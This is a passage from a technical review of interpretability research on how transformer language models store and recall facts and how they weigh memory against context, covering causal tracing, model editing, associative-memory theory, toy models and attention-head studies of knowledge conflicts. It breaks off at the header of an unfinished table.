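After the edit about Curie, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it did not start describing Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine. Like the edit to Canada's capital, this edit works in only one direction. In tests across layers and tokens, edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over to rephrased prompts best around layer 18, close to the peak from causal tracing. The paper takes this agreement as confirmation that the layers store facts where tracing had pointed.

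### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the agreement between tracing and editing holds for individual facts as well as on average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers where its tracing effect is stronger. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects well outside the layers that editing methods usually change, yet edits to the usual layers still worked.

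The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject, which closely imitates causal tracing, but tracing still added only about 3 points.

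In Hase and colleagues' reading, tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows where the model's vectors carry information about a fact, and editing shows where changing the weights best alters the output. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have accumulated: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers around usually damages it badly. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with revealing the importance of the last subject token, where ROME works best on average.

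An edit can override a stored fact without removing it. Suppose the stored fact gives Paris a logit of 6, and an edit in another layer gives Rome a logit of 10. Rome then gets about 98 per cent of the probability the two share, though the weights that favour Paris are unchanged. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that it held the original one. This means Meng and colleagues can't use successful edits as evidence of where the original was stored. Their conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable supports this conclusion, since it implies that edits should succeed in any of those layers, wherever the original fact was. The tracing results don't depend on editing and have to be judged separately.

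Later work has mostly accepted the objection. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, cite it and a related suspicion that ROME merely inserts a "loud" fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, took the mismatch as a sign that researchers understood little about recall, and studied how a model retrieves a fact, not only where it stores it.

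### From subject to answer in three steps

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They left the prompts intact and blocked parts of the computation. They derived a three-step account of recall from the results.

In the first step, early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last subject token. For "Iron Man", words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" come to rank highly when the vector is read with the logit lens. Geva and colleagues measured the share of a vector's top 50 words, leaving out common words, that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. For the average of the subject's input embeddings, it was only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2. Setting the feed-forward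 outputs at this token to zero for ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88 per cent, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent. This is good evidence that feed-forward layers supply information about the subject, though the measure counts any related word, not just the fact in question.

In the second step, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position. Attention knockout, the experiment that supports this, sets the attention scores from the last position to chosen earlier positions to $-\infty$. Softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so the last position can't attend to those positions. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J), because with only one layer blocked, the information might already have passed between the same positions in an earlier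 layer. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the subject's tokens had its effect in later layers, where it lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent. The relation therefore seems to arrive first, and the order was the same whether the subject came early or late in the sentence.

In the third step, attention heads extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject. In 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the model's final answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention output at the last position, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward outputs. Extraction depends on both the subject and the other words in the prompt, since blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2 per cent and blocking attention to the other words lowered it to 31.5 per cent.

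The heads also do more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. When attention ranked the answer first, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment step. When Geva and colleagues gave attention the subject's vectors from early layers, which had little enrichment, the extraction rate dropped by up to half. However, nearly a third of the prompts showed no visible extraction by attention, and the account relies on reading intermediate vectors as words, which is only an approximation.

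### Partial answers that add up

Chughtai and colleagues examined the last position more closely, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. The step from the residual stream to the logits is nearly linear, so they could calculate how much each head or feed-forward layer adds directly to each word's logit. They also split each head's contribution by the tokens it attended to.

"Summing Up the Facts" distinguishes four sources of the answer to the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Subject heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, such as Italy and Rome, often regardless of which attribute the prompt asks for. For example, a head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads attend to the relation and promote countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. Feed-forward layers at the last position also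 promote many countries, but don't favour the right one.

The right answer gets the highest total score because several components each raise it, while differing in which other words they raise. Chughtai and colleagues call this kind of recall additive. Most of the components would not produce the right answer alone. Suppose that subject heads add 3 to the score for Rome and 2 to the score for Italy, and relation heads add 3 to Spain and 2 to Italy. Neither group ranks Italy first, but Italy's total is 4, and Rome and Spain have 3 each.

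The additive account differs from the three-step account, in which the relation guides attention to the right attribute. The two accounts can be combined, since some subject heads still depend on the relation to determine where they attend. The additive account also gives an example of the blind spot in tracing. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads to test whether they depend on the subject, performance did not fall on average. A method that damages only the subject would therefore find little or no contribution from these heads, although they help produce the answer.

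Chughtai and colleagues used a small, hand-written dataset and counted a fact as known if the right answer was among the model's ten most likely words. Their attribution method also measures only direct effects on the output. Feed-forward layers enrich the subject's representation, but this affects the output through later attention heads, so the method doesn't attribute the effect to those layers. The finding that feed-forward layers supply facts at the subject token is therefore consistent with the finding that they only promote a general category at the last position.

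### Lookup at the last position, and suppression in the final layer

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) attributes a larger role to feed-forward layers at the last position. The study mainly used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 225 prompts asking for a country's capital. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, move the country's name to the last position. The more these heads attend to the name, the more strongly their output points towards it (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90).

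The next feed-forward layer makes the country's name stand out. Lv and colleagues approximated that layer's output as a weighted sum of the preceding heads' outputs, plus the layer's input and a remainder. In layer 9, the head that carries the country had a weight of 0.08, while ten of the other eleven had negative weights, so the feed-forward layer partly cancels those ten heads' outputs. A deep feed-forward layer then adds a component that turns the vector from "France" towards "Paris". Lv and colleagues compare this to applying the function `get_capital(X)` to the country.

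This is hard to reconcile with the finding that feed-forward layers at the last position promote capitals in general rather than the correct one. The difference could come from method or from model size, since Pythia-2.8B is more than 20 times larger than GPT-2 small. But Lv and colleagues report the same steps in models up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Lv and colleagues also found that the final layer suppresses correct predictions. Its attention heads add frequent words, and its feed-forward layer pushes the vector towards a kind of average word from the training text. The effect appeared in every model and task they tried, and reducing it made the models more confident in correct answers. They interpret the suppression as protection against overconfidence, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. That is plausible, but finding the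 suppression doesn't show why it developed.

Suppression also complicates ablation and tracing. Removing a component that takes part in recall could make the right answer more likely. Zhang and Nanda point out that experiments measuring only probability can miss such a component if the damaged prompt has already reduced the answer's probability to nearly zero, since the probability can hardly fall further.

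### Are feed-forward layers the main store?

The strongest evidence that feed-forward layers are the main store is probably the experiment that removed their outputs at the subject token, because it needed no added noise and compared them directly with attention at the same token. Causal tracing supports the same conclusion, with less certainty about which layers matter. Editing experiments are weaker evidence because they show which weights are suited to holding a new association, while the original fact could still be stored elsewhere. Meng and colleagues found that the model merely repeated the new statement after changes to late attention layers, whereas changes to one feed-forward matrix carried over to other wordings.

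Attention heads also hold some facts. Geva and colleagues passed the raw embeddings of subject tokens through the weights of individual heads, with no feed-forward layer involved, and took the ten top-ranked words from each head. In 30.2 per cent of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten words for at least one head. In GPT-2, these links between subject and answer were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. Lv and colleagues found that one of the heads that move the country's name in GPT-2 small can also produce its capital, even from the country's raw embedding. This head is mostly inactive on unrelated tasks.

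Equating feed-forward layers with memory is therefore an approximation even in the GPT-type models that most of these studies used, and it may be a poor one elsewhere. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened on attention and feed-forward layers across several model families. In GPT-type models, early feed-forward layers were again key to storing facts. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, facts were more concentrated in attention. A detector that treats feed-forward activity as the mark of recall and attention as the mark of grounding could therefore confuse the two in a Qwen model, even when the prompt contains no passage.

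## Small models trained to separate storage from use of context

Researchers who study a released model can't choose which facts it saw during training or how often, and for many models they can't find out. Some researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on invented facts. They keep some associations constant throughout training, so the model can store them in its weights, and change others with every prompt, so the model has to use the prompt to get them right consistently. The drawback is that the tasks are artificial and the models often have only one or two layers.

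### A weight matrix as a memory

The theory behind many of these experiments treats a weight matrix as an associative memory, as ROME does with one feed-forward matrix. Give each input token $x$ a key $e_x$ of length 1, and each output token $y$ a vector $u_y$. To store $N$ pairs in which $x$ leads to $f(x)$, add up one outer product for each pair:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

Multiplying this matrix by a stored key gives

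$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} u_{f(x')}\,(e_{x'} \cdot e_x)$$

The first term is the value we want, and the sum is interference from the other pairs. If the keys are orthogonal, their dot products are zero, so there is no interference.

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ orthogonal keys. Random keys are nearly orthogonal when $d$ is large, but their small overlaps add up. Zhong and colleagues calculate that the squared length of the interference is about $N/d$ times that of the value. So the value vector itself can be recovered only if $N$ isn't much larger than $d$.

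A language model only needs the right token to score highest, which is much easier. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a matrix can then store about $d^2$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The right token scores about 1. A wrong token's score is a sum of about $N$ products of two such dot products, each about $1/d$ in size with a random sign, so they mostly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{N}/d$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, a typical wrong score is 0.1 and the highest is probably about 0.4. The right token still scores highest, even though the interference has about ten times the squared length of the value.

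The matrix has $d^2$ parameters, so its capacity is roughly proportional to its parameter count. Nichani and colleagues also prove that no other method could do much better. Their result requires keys that are only nearly orthogonal, since exactly orthogonal keys would limit the matrix to $d$ pairs. It also assumes that each input has its own output. Without this assumption, the capacity may fall to about $d$. For a feed-forward layer with $m$ units, the capacity is about $md$.

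### Attention can store facts too

Nichani and colleagues then gave a one-layer transformer a recall task. Each prompt contains a subject token and a relation token among random noise tokens, and the model has to produce the answer for that pair. They describe two ways to build a model that always succeeds. In the first, attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their vectors, and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to the answer. The second needs no feed-forward layer, because the value matrices, which determine what a head brings over from a token, map the subject to all of its answers and the relation to all answers of that kind. Only the right answer receives both contributions, similar to the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B.

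Trained models could also compensate for fewer feed-forward parameters with more attention parameters. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, accuracy stayed near 100 per cent when Nichani and colleagues made this change, provided that attention was large enough to find the two relevant tokens. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect facts in feed-forward layers, which makes the reported difference between GPT-type and Qwen models less surprising. The theory doesn't establish that either family uses such a memory, and Nichani and colleagues leave that question open for larger models.

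Attention also acts as temporary memory for the prompt. According to Zhong and colleagues, its exponential matching reduces the dimension needed for accurate retrieval from about $N$ to about $\log^2 N$. One head can therefore hold both lasting associations in its weights and temporary ones from the prompt, so activity in that head is weak evidence that an answer is grounded in the prompt.

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, work out what happens when lasting and temporary memories favour different words. In their two-layer model, a feed-forward layer stores how often each word followed another in training. An induction head reads the prompt: if the prompt contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head finds the earlier "A" and copies "B". After a word $q$, the score of a candidate $v$ is essentially

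$$\text{score}(v) = c\,A_v + \log \pi(v \mid q)$$

where $A_v$ is the attention the head pays to $v$, $c$ is the head's strength, and $\pi$ is the frequency from training.

Suppose Paris followed $q$ half the time in training and Rome 1 per cent of the time, but the prompt contains $q$ followed by Rome. If the head puts 0.8 of its attention on Rome and $c = 1$, Rome scores $0.8 - 4.6 = -3.8$ and Paris scores $-0.7$, so the answer from memory ranks higher. With $c = 10$, Rome scores 3.4, so the answer from the prompt ranks higher. Someone who knew this model's design could read the two terms separately, even when both favour Paris, but the total score alone would not show how much each had contributed.

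### What each layer learns first

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of characters in which one character served as a trigger. Each sequence had its own correct character, which followed the trigger half the time. A noise token, the same in every sequence, followed the trigger the rest of the time. The model could therefore learn the noise token in its weights, but had to find the correct character in the prompt.

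After training, the full model predicted the noise token about half the time, which matches the data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the correct character a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to attend to the correct character after earlier triggers and to ignore the noise token. Storage and use of context are almost completely separate in this model, and the effect of removing the layer supports assigning them to different components.

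The model learned the noise token first. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly, so it can link the trigger to the noise token from a few examples. Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence, which weakens the same signal by a factor of about the vocabulary size. Attention therefore needs many more examples to learn the link reliably, and by then the feed-forward layer has learned it.

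The split results from training and isn't necessary. In a model with no feed-forward layers, the value matrix learned both tasks and stored the noise association in a small, separate part of itself. Chen and colleagues define an association as a prediction that depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "in". They count factual recall as reasoning from context because the model must combine a subject with a relation. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that feed-forward layers learn last-token associations, but it doesn't test where the model stores facts.

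### Freezing one part at random values

A more direct test of storage is to prevent one part of the network from learning. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard transformer with three variants. The first kept its feed-forward weights at their random starting values. The second kept its query and key weights, which determine where each head attends, at theirs. In the third, called MixiT, every head mixed the positions in a fixed random way that ignored the input.

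In the retrieval task, the model was given up to 30 freshly generated key-value pairs and had to return the value of one key. In the k-hop task, it had to chain several such lookups within a sequence. In the memorisation task, it had to learn 262,144 random pairs, and the prompt did not contain the answer.

| | Standard | Feed-forward frozen | Query and key frozen | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
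| k-hop accuracy (%) | 99.99 | 99.89 | 96.73 | 48.58 |
| Memorisation accuracy (%) | 100 | 19 | 69 | 67 |
| Bits memorised per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| Trainable parameters (memorisation) | 790,400 | 394,880 | 724,352 | 724,736 |

Freezing the feed-forward layers left retrieval intact but badly damaged memorisation. MixiT shows the opposite pattern. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the model with frozen feed-forward layers has only half as many trainable parameters, but that model also stored less than half as much per parameter. It still memorised 19 per cent of the pairs, almost 50,000, which must be stored in the attention weights or the embeddings.

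Attention also helped with memorisation. Freezing the query and key weights removed only 8 per cent of the trainable parameters, but accuracy fell by 31 points. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers work together in memorisation, though feed-forward layers matter more. Retrieval barely suffered when the query and key weights stayed random. The vectors that reach those weights can still change during training, and this was enough for induction heads to form. Using the prompt therefore seems to require attention that responds to the input, but not trained query and key weights.

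Dong and colleagues trained each model on one task at a time, so the table shows what each part is needed for. It does not show how memorising and retrieving would be split between the parts of a single model that had to do both.

### Strategies that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer, with attention but no feed-forward layers, on a task it could solve from either context or memory. Each prompt contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by an unlabelled image of one of the two characters. The model could copy the label of the matching image, or it could learn the labels in its weights, because each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training.

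To see which strategy the model was using, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. At first the model learned to follow the prompt, but after much longer training it gave the labels it had memorised. But it still relied on the prompt to produce them. When the right label appeared in the prompt beside the wrong image, the model gave that label 98.7 per cent of the time. When the label was missing from the prompt, accuracy was barely above chance. The model used its weights to identify the right label and then copied it from the prompt.

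The same second-layer heads did the copying under both strategies, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the model, which behaved as before except at the very start of training. Removing the shared heads would destroy both abilities. A detector that uses copying as a sign of grounding would mislabel the later answers, because the weights determined what to copy in them.

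The strategies also helped each other develop. When the labels changed with every prompt, so that memorising them was useless, a new model struggled to learn from the prompt. It learned quickly once Singh and colleagues gave it the finished second layer from the original run. A second layer from a model that had only learned to use memorised labels also worked, if they took it from the middle of training. But once the strategy of using memorised labels had fully formed, copying from the prompt no longer emerged, even on data that allowed it. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

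They capture it in a small mathematical model with the loss

$$L = (L_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{weights}} + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is a part that only the context strategy uses, $d$ is a part that only the weight strategy uses, and both losses also depend on shared parts. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at once. The model learns the context strategy faster because $a$ is smaller. If $\mu$ is above zero, the context strategy can never bring the loss to zero, and the weight strategy eventually replaces it. If $\mu$ is zero, the context strategy stays.

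In the original data, the matching image was a different drawing of the same character, which put the context strategy at a disadvantage. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing instead, the model kept following the prompt.

### Answers that need both sources

Some prompts don't contain the answer but still determine which fact the model should recall. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," which should continue with "Greece". The first two pairs show that the answer should be a country, and the model recalls the Parthenon's country from its weights.

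One experiment used a two-layer transformer trained on 256 invented subjects with eight attributes each. In the training text, the filler words between a subject and an attribute indicated which kind of attribute would follow. The model learned these facts well, but when the prompt used examples instead of the filler words, its accuracy was close to zero. Fine-tuning on prompts with examples for half of the subjects then taught it to answer such prompts for the other half too. The facts about those subjects must already have been in the weights, so a model's failure to recall a fact from one kind of prompt doesn't show that it lacks the fact.

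To explain this, Vasudeva and colleagues built a simpler, attention-only model. A relation head adds 1 to the score of every attribute of the requested kind, and a subject head subtracts 1 from every attribute that doesn't belong to the subject. When the model is asked for the Parthenon's country, Greece scores 1, Italy scores $1 - 1 = 0$, the year the Parthenon was built scores 0, and the year of some other building scores −1. In this account, fine-tuning trains the relation head to identify the requested kind of attribute from the examples, while the subject head's stored facts stay the same.

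In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) place the facts in a frozen feed-forward layer and train only attention. The model receives two subject-answer pairs and a new subject, and must first name the relation and then give the answer. The feed-forward layer can supply whichever member of a subject-relation-answer triplet is missing, so it helps the model interpret the prompt as well as recall the fact.

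To name the relation, the model has to keep track of which answer belongs to which subject. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the attention on the first subject and its answer, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ the attention on the second pair. The right relation's lead over one that swaps the two answers is proportional to

$$(v_1 - v_3)(v_2 - v_4)$$

With equal attention on all four tokens, the lead is zero and the model can only guess. Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give a lead of 0.09, while 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give −0.09, so the model picks the wrong relation. Training produces a successful pattern, with equal weights within each pair but different weights for the two pairs. After fine-tuning on only eight sequences, the model often named the relation with high accuracy. The proof depends on a specially built feed-forward layer, but Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained that layer instead.

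Naming a single source for the answer is misleading in these tasks. The word "Greece" comes from the weights, but with different examples the model should give a year instead. A test that compares the answer with the prompt would label it as recall, while a test that removes the examples could suggest that it depended on context. Anyone building a detector has to specify whether it should identify the source of the fact or anything that influenced the answer.

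### What carries over to large models

Pythia-1B seems to learn in the same order. Chen and colleagues examined versions of the model saved at different points in training and found that it learned to predict "the" after "to" or "in" long before it learned to pick the right name from a sentence or to recall that Madrid is in Spain.

They then applied LASER, which keeps only a matrix's strongest components, to some of the trained model's feed-forward matrices. For "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 49.9 to 2.7 per cent, and that of "Spain" rose from 7.9 to 30.0 per cent. The prompt doesn't say which country Madrid is in, so the model had to recall it, and removing part of the feed-forward weights made that easier. The removed part evidently held a tendency to predict "the", which competed with the fact much as the noise token competed with the correct character in the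 small model.

The benefit is less consistent on harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LASER raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 per cent when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 82.7 to 82.3 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0 to 53.8 per cent.

Singh and colleagues repeated their test with identical images in 12-layer transformers that had feed-forward layers, and the models again kept following the prompt. But these models were trained on labelled images, not ordinary text. The failure to recall facts from examples alone probably doesn't carry over to models trained on ordinary text, because that text contains lists and tables that pair subjects with attributes. The clean separation in Chen and colleagues' small model also depended on a task in which the learned association never helped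 to find the correct character. In ordinary text, what a model remembers often helps it interpret the passage, so there is less reason for training to keep recall and use of context separate.

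## Attention heads that favour memory or context

In models trained on ordinary text, researchers mostly compare recall and use of context through knowledge conflicts. They measure how much each attention head adds to each answer's logit. In the earlier worked example, the weights gave Paris a logit of 6 and Rome a logit of 1. Suppose the prompt says the tower is in Rome, and a head copies that word and adds 7 to its logit. Rome's logit is now 8 against 6 for Paris, so Rome gets $e^8/(e^8+e^6)$, or about 88 per cent, of the probability the two words share. The remembered answer is still present in the residual stream, and without the copying head Paris would have the higher logit again.

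### Scaling a single head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries. Each of their 62,992 prompts contains a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. The training text of the Pythia models is public, so the researchers could count how often each country and city appears in it. Pythia-1.4B gave the remembered capital more often when the country appeared often in that text, and it followed the prompt less often when the false capital appeared often. Larger models relied more on memory overall.

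To score a head, Yu and colleagues took the vector $o_h$ that it adds to the residual stream and compared its direct effect on the two cities:

$$s_h = o_h \cdot u_{\text{context}} - o_h \cdot u_{\text{memory}}$$

Here $u$ is a city's vector in the unembedding matrix. The copying head in the Paris example scores $7 - 0 = 7$, so it is a context head. A memory head has a negative score. They computed the scores on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory. The scores varied between batches, but some of the model's 384 heads consistently favoured one answer. From those heads they picked one memory head, in layer 15, and one context head, in layer 19.

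They then multiplied a head's value vectors by a constant. The best constant for the memory head was −0.7, which raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26 to 86.2 per cent and lowered the share from memory from 43 to 4 per cent. A negative constant reverses the head's contribution, which has a larger effect than removing it. For example, if a memory head supplies 4 of the 6 points in the score for Paris, removing the head leaves 2, but multiplying its output by −0.7 turns the 4 into −2.8 and leaves −0.8. So one head's output can decide the answer, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how much the head matters at its normal strength.

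Pushing the model towards memory was harder than pushing it towards context. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of remembered answers to only 50 per cent, and Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough when the facts are in feed-forward layers. The subtitle of *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall", describes the same asymmetry.

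The memory head also seems to retrieve places rather than remembered facts in general. Its weights mostly promote words related to geography. When Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and constants to CounterFact, which covers many other kinds of fact, answers from memory and from the prompt both became rarer and invalid answers became more common.

### Groups of heads, and what happens without them

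Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for whole groups of such heads. They first blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt in GPT-2 XL. Information about the question arrived first, as in recall without a passage, and information from the false statement arrived later. Suppose the prompt contains "The capital of France is Rome" but the model still answers Paris. Blocking attention to "Rome" makes Paris more likely, but blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence makes Paris less likely, so the model is using the passage's mention of France to recall the capital. Attention to a passage is therefore not a reliable sign of grounding.

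Jin and colleagues also gave the model a true statement followed by a false one. The model gave the true answer 97.6 per cent of the time, and seemed to copy it from the true statement instead of extracting it from the country's name. Memory may still have determined which statement it copied from, much as Singh and colleagues' small model used its weights to choose a label and then copied it. The true statement coming first may also have helped.

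To find the heads, Jin and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to each head's output $H_h$:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|H_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial H_h}\right|$$

A head's memory score is $I_h$ with the remembered answer as the target, minus $I_h$ with the prompt's answer as the target. The context score reverses the subtraction. The top 5 per cent of heads on each score are called memory heads and context heads, which gives 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads in each group. The logit lens supported these labels, since the two groups ranked different answers first. However, the 5 per cent cut-off fixes the size of each group, so that size doesn't show how many heads specialise. The absolute value in the formula also removes the direction of a head's effect, so a head could score highly by suppressing an answer.

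To choose which heads to prune, Jin and colleagues scored them with a more careful method called path patching. They ran each prompt normally, then again with the false answer replaced by a placeholder. They then repeated the normal run with one head's output taken from the altered run and all other heads held fixed. The head's score is how much this changed the gap between the two answers. They pruned the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use by setting those heads' outputs to zero.

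They found the heads using capitals only, then tested them on other relations. The figures are percentages of answers:

| Model and test | From memory, before and after pruning for memory | From context, before and after pruning for context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, capitals | 59.2 → 97.9 | 40.8 → 68.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, countries | 37.2 → 50.9 | 62.8 → 75.7 |
| GPT-J, capitals | 37.5 → 93.3 | 62.5 → 99.3 |
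| GPT-J, continents | 43.2 → 75.1 | 56.8 → 64.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 46.3 → 98.1 | 53.7 → 97.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, continents | 30.9 → 90.5 | 69.1 → 99.4 |

On questions about capitals, pruning heads to favour memory raised the average share of answers matching memory from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent across eight models. Pruning to favour context raised the share matching the context from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the pruned heads affect which source a model uses. But when GPT-J was pruned to favour context on questions about continents, about 27 per cent of its answers matched neither source, so pruning can also damage a model's ability to answer.

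Jin and colleagues conclude that their memory and context heads are universal, not specific to one type of relation. The heads transferred from capitals to official languages, countries and continents, and from short statements to longer documents. However, all of these relations concern geography, the only field in which Yu and colleagues' memory head had worked.

### How the copied answer pulls ahead

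Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, followed the two answers through the layers of GPT-2 small. Their prompts begin with "Redefine:", make a false statement such as "iPhone was developed by Google", and repeat the sentence without its last word. The model preferred the false answer in 96 per cent of cases. Viewed through the logit lens, both answers' logits at the last position rise steadily, from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 in the final one. After the fifth of the 12 layers, the copied answer pulls ahead, and attention contributes more to its lead than feed-forward layers do. The true answer keeps gaining as it falls behind, so at least in this measurement the two signals coexist. (A passage might also weaken recall inside feed-forward layers, which is a separate question.)

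A few heads have much of the influence over which answer the model gives. Two heads in layer 7 supply 75 per cent of that layer's support for the false answer. Two others, one in each of the last two layers, supply about 70 per cent of all the support for the true answer. They do this by attending to the false answer in the prompt ("Google") and lowering its logit, not by retrieving the true one ("Apple").

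In the Paris example, a head of this kind might subtract 3 from Rome's logit. Rome then has 5 and Paris 6, so Paris gets about 73 per cent of the probability the two share, although the head has added nothing to Paris's logit. The score that Yu and colleagues used classes this as a memory head, although it only suppresses a word from the prompt. It also attends to the same word as the copying heads, so a detector that measured only attention to the passage could not tell them apart.

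Ortu and colleagues increased these two heads' attention to the false answer fivefold. This raised the share of cases in which the true answer won from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three heads raised that share from 30 to 50 per cent.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small met the study's own condition that the model knows the fact. The main results held in both models after they filtered the data properly, but the results were much less stable when the prompts changed.

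The original prompts encourage copying because they repeat the same sentence. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repetition with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). Of GPT-2 small's answers that matched either memory or the context, 49.8 per cent were true with questions and 5.0 per cent with repeated sentences. Rewording the prompt was about as effective as strengthening the two suppressing heads, which gave 46.2 per cent on the original prompts. Doing both gave 94.0 per cent, but the model then answered more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts with some other word. We would expect this if the heads suppress the copied answer without supplying the true one.

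Subject matter also affected the result. Strengthening the two heads made true answers more common than false ones for vehicles, computers and internet products, but in every other category GPT-2 small still mostly copied the false answer. More than half of the original prompts concern vehicles or computers, and many of the product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator".

In Llama-3.1-8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the copied answer. Disabling it, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers from 15 to only 22 per cent. They can't tell whether this model spreads the work over more heads or whether the logit lens misses the relevant ones. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that heads specialise by domain, and more so in larger models. The two results may be compatible, because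 if each domain has its own heads, averaging over many domains would make a large model look unspecialised.

### Heads that reverse their effect

A persuasive false passage also misleads models more often than a single false sentence does. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which models followed fluent counter-evidence 96 per cent of the time. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025), Google's Gemma-2B named the correct capital 94.1 per cent of the time without a passage, 15.1 per cent after one false sentence, and 1.1 per cent after a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer.

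Li and colleagues removed one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. They call the top four context heads. In the sense used so far they would be memory heads, since removing them helps the answer in the prompt. They then removed the same heads when the prompt contained a coherent paragraph:

| Layer and head | False answer, after one sentence | False answer, after a paragraph | Remembered answer, after one sentence | Remembered answer, after a paragraph |
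|---|---|---|---|---|
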